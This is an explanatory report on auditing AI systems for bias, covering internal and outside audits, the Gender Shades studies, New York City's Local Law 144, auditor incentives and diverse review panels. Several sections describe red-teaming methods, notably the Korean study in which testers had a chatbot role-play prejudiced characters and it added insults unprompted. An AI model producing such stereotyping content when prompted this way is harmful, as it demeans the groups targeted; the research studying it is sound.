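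3. Collecting documents: they gather the records on the model and its data, which show that 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger.
4. Testing: they try inputs chosen to cause the failures in the table, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the example, they find that the detector works less well for some groups with few training photographs.
5. Reflection: auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs. They might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on.

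An outsider using the finished booth might notice that it misses older people's smiles but could not look up the ages in the training data. The internal auditors can also act before any customer uses the booth. Raji and colleagues say the same process might lead a developer to cancel a riskier product, such as a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

Both examples are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but do not show that it works. The paper also does not specify how large a difference between groups a company should accept, and the engineers would need that figure to finish the repairs. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and warn that audits can turn into reputation management.

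Developers often know where bias may start. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) studied four AI projects at a Brazilian software company, including a sign-language translator and a robot that applies lipstick for people with disabilities. The 25 staff who took part recognised six warning signs of bias, among them unbalanced data, unsuitable measures, improvised testing and an oversimplified view of where people would use the product. The study does not show whether products with more of these signs turn out more biased.

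Little public evidence shows how often internal reviews change a release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most audits are internal and that companies don't always disclose them. One of its examples is Twitter's photo-cropping software, which favoured white faces. Both outside researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the software for most image previews. Amsterdam's pilot is a clearer case of an organisation's own test ending a project before full use. But organisations choose which cases to publicise, and they are unlikely to publicise a review that managers ignored.

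### What happens to a finding inside a company

Some of the best evidence on ignored findings comes from red teamers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees worked for technology companies, universities, government projects and outside testing firms. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

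Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the product, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester's team broke into a weather forecasting product and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The developers had no way to fix the weakness, and managers ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders. On the fifth day of an exercise, another tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

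Both testers worked for outside firms, so hiring outsiders did not protect the work from pressure. Unequal numbers and seniority can add to the pressure. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

Some organisations also limited what testers could look for. One tester received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Testing with this list could catch an insult but would miss a chatbot that steered women towards lower-paid jobs. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant.

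Knowledge of the system also had a drawback. One interviewee said that testers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers had already defended it. Experts on the setting could also misjudge it. Psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, but users who would have accepted a long questionnaire from a therapist became impatient when the chatbot asked the same questions.

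An outside standard may make internal findings harder for managers to dismiss. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app said its early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She did not say that this delayed the launch, but Apple's requirement would still have applied if her managers had told the testers to stop.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through referrals from other participants, and most of the accounts come from only one witness. The interviews show ways a finding can lose its effect, but not how often this happens, in China or elsewhere.

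### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known outside audit of AI bias, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ without needing the companies' cooperation. The products label a face as male or female. The researchers built their own test set because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing set and 86% of another. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker.

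The table gives the share of faces that each product labelled wrongly in spring 2017.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, so a buyer who saw only those figures could not have known that two of the products misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Results for all women or all darker-skinned people would also have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people.

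Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on South African members alone, because poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap. These members' portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern remained, and all of the errors Microsoft's classifier made in this group were on darker-skinned women. Official portraits are easier to classify than most photographs, so the error rates in ordinary use could have been higher.

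### Did the audit cause the improvement?

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. *Actionable Auditing*, their 2019 paper, reports large improvements at the three companies named in the first audit. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

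| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

It is tempting to conclude that the named companies improved more than the others. A fair estimate of the audit's effect would be

$$\text{effect} = (\text{fall in gap at named companies}) - (\text{fall in gap at other companies})$$

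The first term averages about 22 points, but the second is unknown because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

The second term has a plausible limit. If Amazon's gap had also fallen by 22 points, it would have started at about 54 points, and Amazon's product would have got more than half of darker-skinned women wrong, which is worse than guessing. Kairos's gap would have started at about 45 points. The named companies therefore probably improved more than Amazon and Kairos.

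It is harder to establish whether the audit caused the improvement. The auditors chose the first three companies partly for their market share, and prominent companies might have improved faster anyway. The improvement was largest for darker-skinned women, which fits a response to the audit, but the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already below 1% and could hardly fall. Better evidence is that Microsoft and IBM both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

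A later study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the same four groups. By October 2019, after the second audit had named Amazon, Amazon's gap on the male-or-female task was only 0.5 points. Clarifai, which neither audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs. The earlier tests used different photographs, so 31.4 and 0.5 are not directly comparable, but Clarifai's result shows that the celebrity test could still reveal a large gap.

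*Saving Face* also shows how narrow the improvement could be. When the products had to estimate a person's age to within eight years, the accuracy gap between the best-served group and darker-skinned women was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. It was 11.2 points for Clarifai, whose age estimates were less accurate overall than either company's. Companies seem to have improved at the task on which auditors had embarrassed them. But nobody had measured the age gaps earlier, so they might have shrunk too.

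The auditors were not entirely independent. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* appeared, and Buolamwini helped judge whether her own audit had worked. Neither fact makes the error rates less reliable, because other researchers could repeat the tests.

### Outputs, internals and documents

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the products' outputs, but some kinds of bias are hard to find without more access.

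| Access | What an auditor can do | Example | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send in chosen cases and compare groups | Swapping names on résumés | The cause, and the settings that customers use |
| Model internals | Look for signs of a person's group inside the model, and test a correction | Karvonen and Marks's direction for race | Wrong labels, and how staff act on the output |
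| User data and documents | Recalculate errors for real people, and check labels, thresholds and complaints | Smart Check's unrepresentative training files | Anything nobody recorded |

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can prove that a difference exists. Outsiders can make tests of those outputs more realistic, for instance by replaying public chat conversations, but they may not know how the company produces its own figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a test modelled on *Gender Shades*, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who accepted every answer would have had an error rate closer to 17%.

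Documents can also reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai all sold software that names the celebrity in a photograph. Testing it only on celebrities it can name won't show who is missing from its list of names. *Saving Face* found that about 74% of the celebrities on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% on a list that Microsoft had released. Amazon did not publish its list, so the researchers could not check it.

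More access also creates risks for the people in the data. To measure errors for a small group, auditors need more faces, health records or job applications from that group. *Saving Face* describes how IBM collected photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people shown, to make its data more diverse. An auditor could instead run tests on the company's computers and take away only the totals, but would then have to trust the company to supply complete records.

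### Reporting a flaw without being sued

Companies sometimes object to uninvited tests. An auditor may breach a product's terms of service or risk a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. Security researchers, who have faced this problem for longer, often tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to respond before they publish. Buolamwini and Gebru similarly sent the three companies a version of their paper that named none of them in December 2017, and published the names in February 2018.

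*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more formal system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would also pass reports to other affected companies, because a flaw in one model often appears in others.

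This would help with bias, but a bias report is harder to produce than a security report. One input may be enough to demonstrate a security hole, while a bias test that swaps the names on résumés may need more than a thousand applications. The company's software might flag such a test as abuse and suspend the account halfway through. A safe harbour for bias research would therefore have to permit large automated tests, but it would not oblige the company to fix anything.

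### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers and employment agencies to obtain a bias audit from an independent outside auditor no more than a year before they use certain automated hiring or promotion tools. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

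The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines for tools that select candidates as

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the notice's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517 = 0.84. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

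Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which would have exposed the pattern in *Gender Shades*. But ratios for small groups are unstable. In the first example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women. Their selection rate is 0.79 times that of white men, the group with the highest rate, and one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but the summary must still include the group's size and selection rate.

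Publishing the counts lets readers check them. In DCWP's own example, one table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the figures for men and women in the next table add up to 172 of 395. The first pair of counts gives an impact ratio of 0.97 and the second gives 0.84.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide the bias that matters to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

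The ratio also does not account for qualifications. A tool could select equal shares of two groups but choose the best candidates from one and random candidates from the other. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect bias against older or disabled applicants.

### When test data may replace real applicants

The rules generally require historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, so the law favours realistic testing. An employer may rely on test data, meaning any other data, only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

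In DCWP's examples, an employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' records. An agency with six months of records, too few for an audit, may use test data again or pool its records with other users'. An employer with enough records from three years of use cannot use test data, but it may pool its records with other employers'.

The rules don't say how many records are enough. The same data can give a precise ratio for men and women but a nearly meaningless one for a small ethnic group, so a single yes-or-no decision about whether there are enough records can't cover every group. Pooling data from several employers provides more records, but a large employer's balanced results could hide a small employer whose tool rejects most Black applicants.

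Missing data is another weakness. DCWP's first example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 100 of them were Black and the tool had selected 30 of those, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that such missing data could often put real tools in breach of the four-fifths rule.

### How many employers complied?

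The first large study of compliance found few audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, for up to 30 minutes each. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law. The students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among those 267.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its managers' opinions count for more than the tool's output, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell this employer from one that uses no tool or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

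Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, although much of that software may fall outside the law. Some companies had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

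Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were above 0.8, a favourable result. Poor results may be missing from the published audits, because an employer who gets one has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply. The law would have succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, and we can't tell from the published audits which is more common.

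The New York State Comptroller's office then audited the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. These were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but DCWP had clearly missed many possible cases.

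According to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP struggled most when employers had disclosed neither an AI tool nor an audit. That is a serious weakness in a system that depends on complaints, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. The city promised improvements. In April 2026 RiskTemplate was advising employers to expect more active enforcement, but this forecast isn't evidence that it had begun.

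Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes stricter state bills that would cover tools even when managers have the main say, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. The right to sue could be especially useful because a court can order a company to hand over records that an outside researcher would never see.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

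Under Local Law 144, an auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But a vendor can choose the auditor, as one does in DCWP's example, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be less thorough. A bill in the New York State Senate would require an "impartial auditor", but its definition requires only objective and impartial judgement and doesn't cover who pays the auditor.

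An auditor could make a client's tool look fairer without falsifying anything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, notes that the law allows an audit to leave out some periods of historical data as long as the summary discloses the choice. Suppose a tool selects half of white applicants, its true impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.78, and each quarter brings about 100 Black and 200 white applicants. The best of four quarters would then show a ratio of about 0.90 on average, purely by chance. Gerchick and colleagues call the broader danger "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick whichever data or models give the most flattering result.

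Defenders of paid audits can reply that auditors have reputations to protect and that some criticise the system themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells auditing software. They identify problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and its impact ratios in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Their firm might gain from stricter rules, and another auditor might gain from lenient ones, so their criticisms need to be checked on their merits.

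One remedy is to make selective reporting easier to detect. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in a central public place, using a standard format and preserving old results. The city could also require auditors to use data from every complete month since the last audit.

Another is to change who hires the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment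 made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

New York could copy most of this by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and recalculating a sample of the impact ratios from the original records. This would be easier than checking a chimney's emissions, because the records stay the same after the auditor leaves. But it would reach only employers who admit the law covers their tools, so the city would also have to inspect some employers who have published nothing.

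## Does a diverse group of reviewers find more bias?

Independent auditors can still miss a bias, and adding more auditors won't help if they all miss the same one. A common argument for diverse reviewers, made in *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), is that development teams can spend months on an internal audit and still struggle to find harmful biases because of their own cultural blind spots. Several studies support parts of this argument, but none of them compares how many faults diverse and uniform panels find in the same AI system.

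### When variety helps

Suppose five people review the city's benefit tool, and each misses any given fault half the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a fault is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If they form two independent groups whose members always notice the same things, the chance is $0.5^2$, or 25%. If all five always notice the same things, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single reviewer.

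| Panel of five | Faults that everyone misses | Harmless outputs that someone flags |
|---|---|---|
| All think alike | 50% | 10% |
| Two like-minded blocs | 25% | 19% |
| Independent | 3% | 41% |

The figures in the last column hold if each reviewer also objects to 10% of harmless outputs. A mixed panel raises more of these false alarms too, so it needs more time to check its reports.

Most real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. If two reviewers have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, then

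$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose the city has one reviewer who misses half of the faults and is choosing a second. A colleague with the same training also misses half, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, so together they miss 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 40% of the faults. An outsider misses 60%, but independently of the first reviewer, so that pair misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, even though the outsider alone finds fewer faults than the colleague.

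Miss rates also vary from fault to fault. Suppose a statistician has a 5% chance of noticing that the form asks people on weekly wages for their monthly income, while a former claimant has a 90% chance. Five statisticians working independently would have a 77% chance of all missing the problem. Replacing one of them with a former claimant would cut that to 8%, but replacing one with a statistician from another ethnic group who had also never claimed a benefit might not change it.

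Reviewers sometimes estimate a quantity instead of searching for faults. For example, they might each judge what share of the city's letters an honest applicant would find accusing, and then average their answers. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one reviewer's error, $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers and $n$ the number of reviewers, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

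To derive this, we add up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, and divide by $n^2$. If one reviewer's typical error is 10 percentage points, $\sigma^2$ is 100. With five reviewers and $\rho = 0.1$, the variance falls to 28, a typical error of 5.3 points. With $\rho = 0.5$, it falls only to 60, a typical error of 7.7 points. Even a thousand reviewers with $\rho = 0.5$ would have a typical error of about 7.1 points, which is worse than five reviewers with $\rho = 0.1$.

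The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If all the reviewers tend to estimate the share 8 points too low, their average will also tend to be 8 points too low, for any $n$.

AI reviewers may be an extreme case of like-minded reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had labelled about 21% of these reviews as AI-generated. The study also had AI agents write new reviews of the papers, and found that AI reviewers varied less in their views than human reviewers. Judging papers is a different task from looking for bias, but a developer that replaced five human reviewers with five runs of one language model could be close to the top row of the table.

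### An experiment with 400 engineers

The best experimental evidence on which people's errors are correlated comes from a study of people who build models. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts a person's maths score from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. About 71% of all the engineers were men. 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

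The data came from an international test of adult skills run by the OECD. Each engineer applied their finished algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, as in the résumé tests of language models.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Three groups received training data that represented the population badly. *Biased programmers or biased data*, an abstract from Columbia Business School, calls this data a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.

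| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers spent more hours on the task |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less and not because they were less biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

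Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the improvement from better data to the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with good data worked harder and responded more to financial and other incentives, which the researchers varied at random within each group. For the benefit tool, this suggests that the city should collect verdicts on a random sample of applications before it spends money on changing who builds the model.

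The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This does not rule out a difference. Only about 20 of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly five in each of the four groups, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference for them.

The result that favours diversity is that engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make similar prediction errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. For example, if two men's errors have a correlation of 0.4 and a man's and a woman's have none, the formula gives a variance of the average of $0.7\sigma^2$ for the two men and $0.5\sigma^2$ for the mixed pair.

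More accurate predictions aren't necessarily fairer, because averaging can't remove an error that the training data causes in everyone's predictions. Cowgill and colleagues report that averaging across groups improved accuracy, but this doesn't establish that it narrowed the gap between men and women.

The experiment found that two men's errors were more likely to match, not that each man's code was more biased. These two claims are easy to confuse, as VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* shows. White engineers of both sexes made up barely more than a quarter of the sample.

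The engineers in the experiment built algorithms and did not look for faults in anyone else's, and review panels seldom average numerical predictions. The experiment also took place some time ago, from May 2019 to January 2020 according to a registry entry by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019). Still, it is good evidence that people with different backgrounds can make different errors on the same technical task, and a mixed panel is useful only if its members do.

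### Interviews with diverse teams

People who work in diverse teams often say that diversity helps them notice bias. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 professionals from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The researchers grouped the answers into six benefits of diversity: noticing bias from different perspectives, empathy with users, recognising discrimination, fairer decisions, wider expertise for complicated problems, and a general safeguard from having more people question assumptions.

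The most convincing account comes from a sign language translation project. One interviewee said a deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink the interaction design, and another said that having someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". Another team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, and other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent.

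These changes were specific to particular products. They support including people who have experience of the problem a product is meant to solve, but they are weaker evidence for the value of general demographic variety. The sign-language team might have gained as much from a deaf consultant, and being mixed in every other respect might not have helped a team that lacked one.

Many of the other statements are predictions about teams the speakers were not in. One interviewee imagined an all-white team and said it might have nobody with the sensitivity to notice racial bias. That may well be true, but the researchers did not count the faults that any team found, measure bias in the finished products or compare the four projects with less diverse ones.

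Nobody reported a drawback of diversity, although earlier research has found communication problems and conflict in mixed teams. The researchers suggest that people may have given socially acceptable answers because the interviews were about fairness and were not anonymous. The paper's account of the interviews is also inconsistent. Each interview reportedly lasted between 23 and 42 minutes, but the recordings total less than five hours, which is enough for at most 12 interviews.

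Participants in the study of "bias smells" by de Souza Santos and colleagues, described earlier, similarly said that homogeneous teams were less likely to question the assumptions in their data and requirements, and that meeting the needs of an absent group took more work later in a project. But both papers cover 25 people on four projects, including a sign-language translator, so they probably describe the same teams and don't independently confirm each other.

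### Testing a chatbot for a stereotype about oneself

Red teaming lets researchers watch what people with relevant experience do, instead of asking them about it. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities by the derogatory word *jibangdae* and often regard their graduates as less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. The researchers provided sample strategies, such as asking the model to play a prejudiced character.

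The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The participant asked the model to imagine a parent interviewing a *jibangdae* tutor and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. The model added insults that were not in the prompt, about the tutor's shabby appearance and unconfident speech.

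Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have considered helpful. They rated a reply as harmful if it treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts. The most common harmful pattern they identified, which appeared 35 times, was an assumption that regional universities or their students were inferior.

It is unclear how much of this reflects bias in ordinary use. Many prompts openly asked for prejudice, such as a sarcastic remark to belittle a job candidate, and a model that complies may be following instructions rather than behaving as it usually does. Participants also judged their own success. Those more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49, but they may have written better prompts or more readily called a reply harmful.

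Participants found the work upsetting. Kim and colleagues measured their feelings before and after the task, and expressed each change as a multiple of its standard deviation across participants. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations, negative feelings by 1.00 and awareness of stigma by 0.71. Participants' regard for their own group fell by 0.47, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and could be due to chance, since the researchers tested several measures. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

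The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, whose reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". These results may understate the risk for an ordinary panel, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had staff trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, and offered a meditation break.

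Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and wanted to take part again, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. They said they were proud when an attack succeeded, had become more critical of AI and felt they were protecting others like themselves. Organisations that recruit people for this work should pay them for their expertise, warn them what they will read and let them stop without losing pay, as these researchers did.

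The study had no comparison group, so graduates of prestigious Seoul universities might have provoked just as many prejudiced replies and found the task just as upsetting. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared in-group and out-group testers and found no significant difference in how often they provoked failures. The Korean participants' experience clearly shaped their prompts, but nothing yet shows that it made them more successful attackers.

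### Which biased decisions worry a crowd?

A large group of reviewers can help decide which of many known problems to investigate. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday decisions in which a language model behaved differently when it played people from different groups. GPT-5.4 took the part of 20 invented people from each racial group, gender identity or political leaning, and chose between two reasonable actions for each of them. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose a given action, the size of the disparity is

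$$\text{disparity} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g$$

In one case, someone lingers outside the front door and tries the handle. The model had 16 of 20 women set off an outdoor siren, but only three of 20 men, which would count as a disparity of 0.65. It usually had the men speak through the doorbell instead.

The researchers searched for such cases, keeping a scenario if its disparity was significant at the 5% level. They could try up to three scenarios for each of 804 combinations of activity and type of group, so up to about 115 combinations could have passed by chance even if the model had treated all groups alike. But most of the cases are probably real, because two other models put the groups in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 cases they reran.

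Those 306 cases were also the only ones the human reviewers saw. Across 8,010 comparisons, 500 American adults chose which of two cases more deserved a review for bias. They therefore ranked disparities the researchers had already found and did not search for new ones.

For race and gender, the size of a disparity had almost no relation to the priority reviewers gave it (correlations of 0.04 and 0.06), and for political leaning the relation was weak (0.26). Reviewers gave more weight to high-stakes decisions and to cases where everyone in a group made the same choice. The top-ranked case took place in a waiting room before a job interview, where 13 of 20 Pacific Islanders joined the other applicants' conversation but no white or Asian person did.

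Reviewers' comments also revealed concerns about cases that look trivial. In a scenario set at a fishing tournament, the model sent most Native American characters to a visitors' tent and most Hispanic characters to join the crowd on the dock. One reviewer objected that this made Native Americans seem less outgoing. An auditor who looked only at hiring or lending would not have examined this case. But the reviewers as a whole ranked it 278th of 306, so anyone who read only the ranking would have missed the objection.

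Other reviewers excused a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. One thought it "definitely fits" that a woman would choose the siren. Another accepted a case about childcare, saying that men are normally less involved with children. When the model had men call a child's caregiver more often than women did, the same person said the numbers seemed wrong. Of the 451 explanations the researchers analysed, 28 dismissed a disparity as realistic, and 13 endorsed one by appealing to a stereotype.

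Such beliefs are a plausible source of the correlated misses in the five-person example. If most of a crowd finds it natural that non-binary people avoid others, adding more people like them won't reveal the problem. Gender cases received the lowest priority overall, even though the model repeatedly gave non-binary characters the same preference for privacy. Reviewers also don't always question generalisations about their own groups, as when one participant wrote that "us Conservatives are patient".

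Small panels would also set unreliable priorities. When the researchers showed the same pair repeatedly, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If people were split to the same degree on every pair, each person would have picked the more popular case about 62% of the time. A majority of five reviewers would then agree with the wider crowd on about 72% of pairs, and a majority of 51 on about 96%, though the crowd's ranking could itself be wrong.

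Alexander and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers must come from diverse backgrounds to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. About 54% of their participants were white, half were women, and twice as many were liberal as conservative. The conclusion seems sensible, but their main results don't compare how members of different groups ranked the same cases, so we can't tell whether a different mix would have challenged more of the stereotypes.

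### The missing experiment

People with relevant experience have noticed particular faults, and engineers from different groups have made different errors. Neither result shows that a diverse panel finds more bias than a uniform one of the same size. To test this, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to panels of varied composition and have each panel review the same system, which would contain known faults.

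For the benefit tool, researchers could prepare a set of forms, outputs and officers' instructions with 40 known faults. They should take many of these faults from complaints and appeals about real systems, because invented faults would be limited to what the researchers can imagine. They should also include harmless outputs that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

The researchers would need to separate the effects of different kinds of diversity. Some panels could consist entirely of statisticians, some entirely of former claimants, and some of both. Within each type of panel, the researchers could vary the mix of ethnicity, sex and age. All panels would have the same number of members, the same amount of time and the same access to documents. Otherwise a mixed panel might do better only because it had an extra hour or could see the training data.

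Each reviewer should first work alone. The researchers could then combine their lists of faults into thousands of possible panels and calculate which faults every member of each panel would have missed. This would directly measure how correlated the reviewers' misses are. Afterwards the real panels should meet and agree on a report, because a junior member or a former claimant may notice a fault but fail to persuade the others.

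Such a trial would be feasible. Suppose uniform panels find 60% of the faults on average and mixed panels find 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between panels of the same type. About 36 five-person panels of each type, or 360 people in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alexander and colleagues recruited more people than that, though former benefit claimants would be harder to find than online survey participants.

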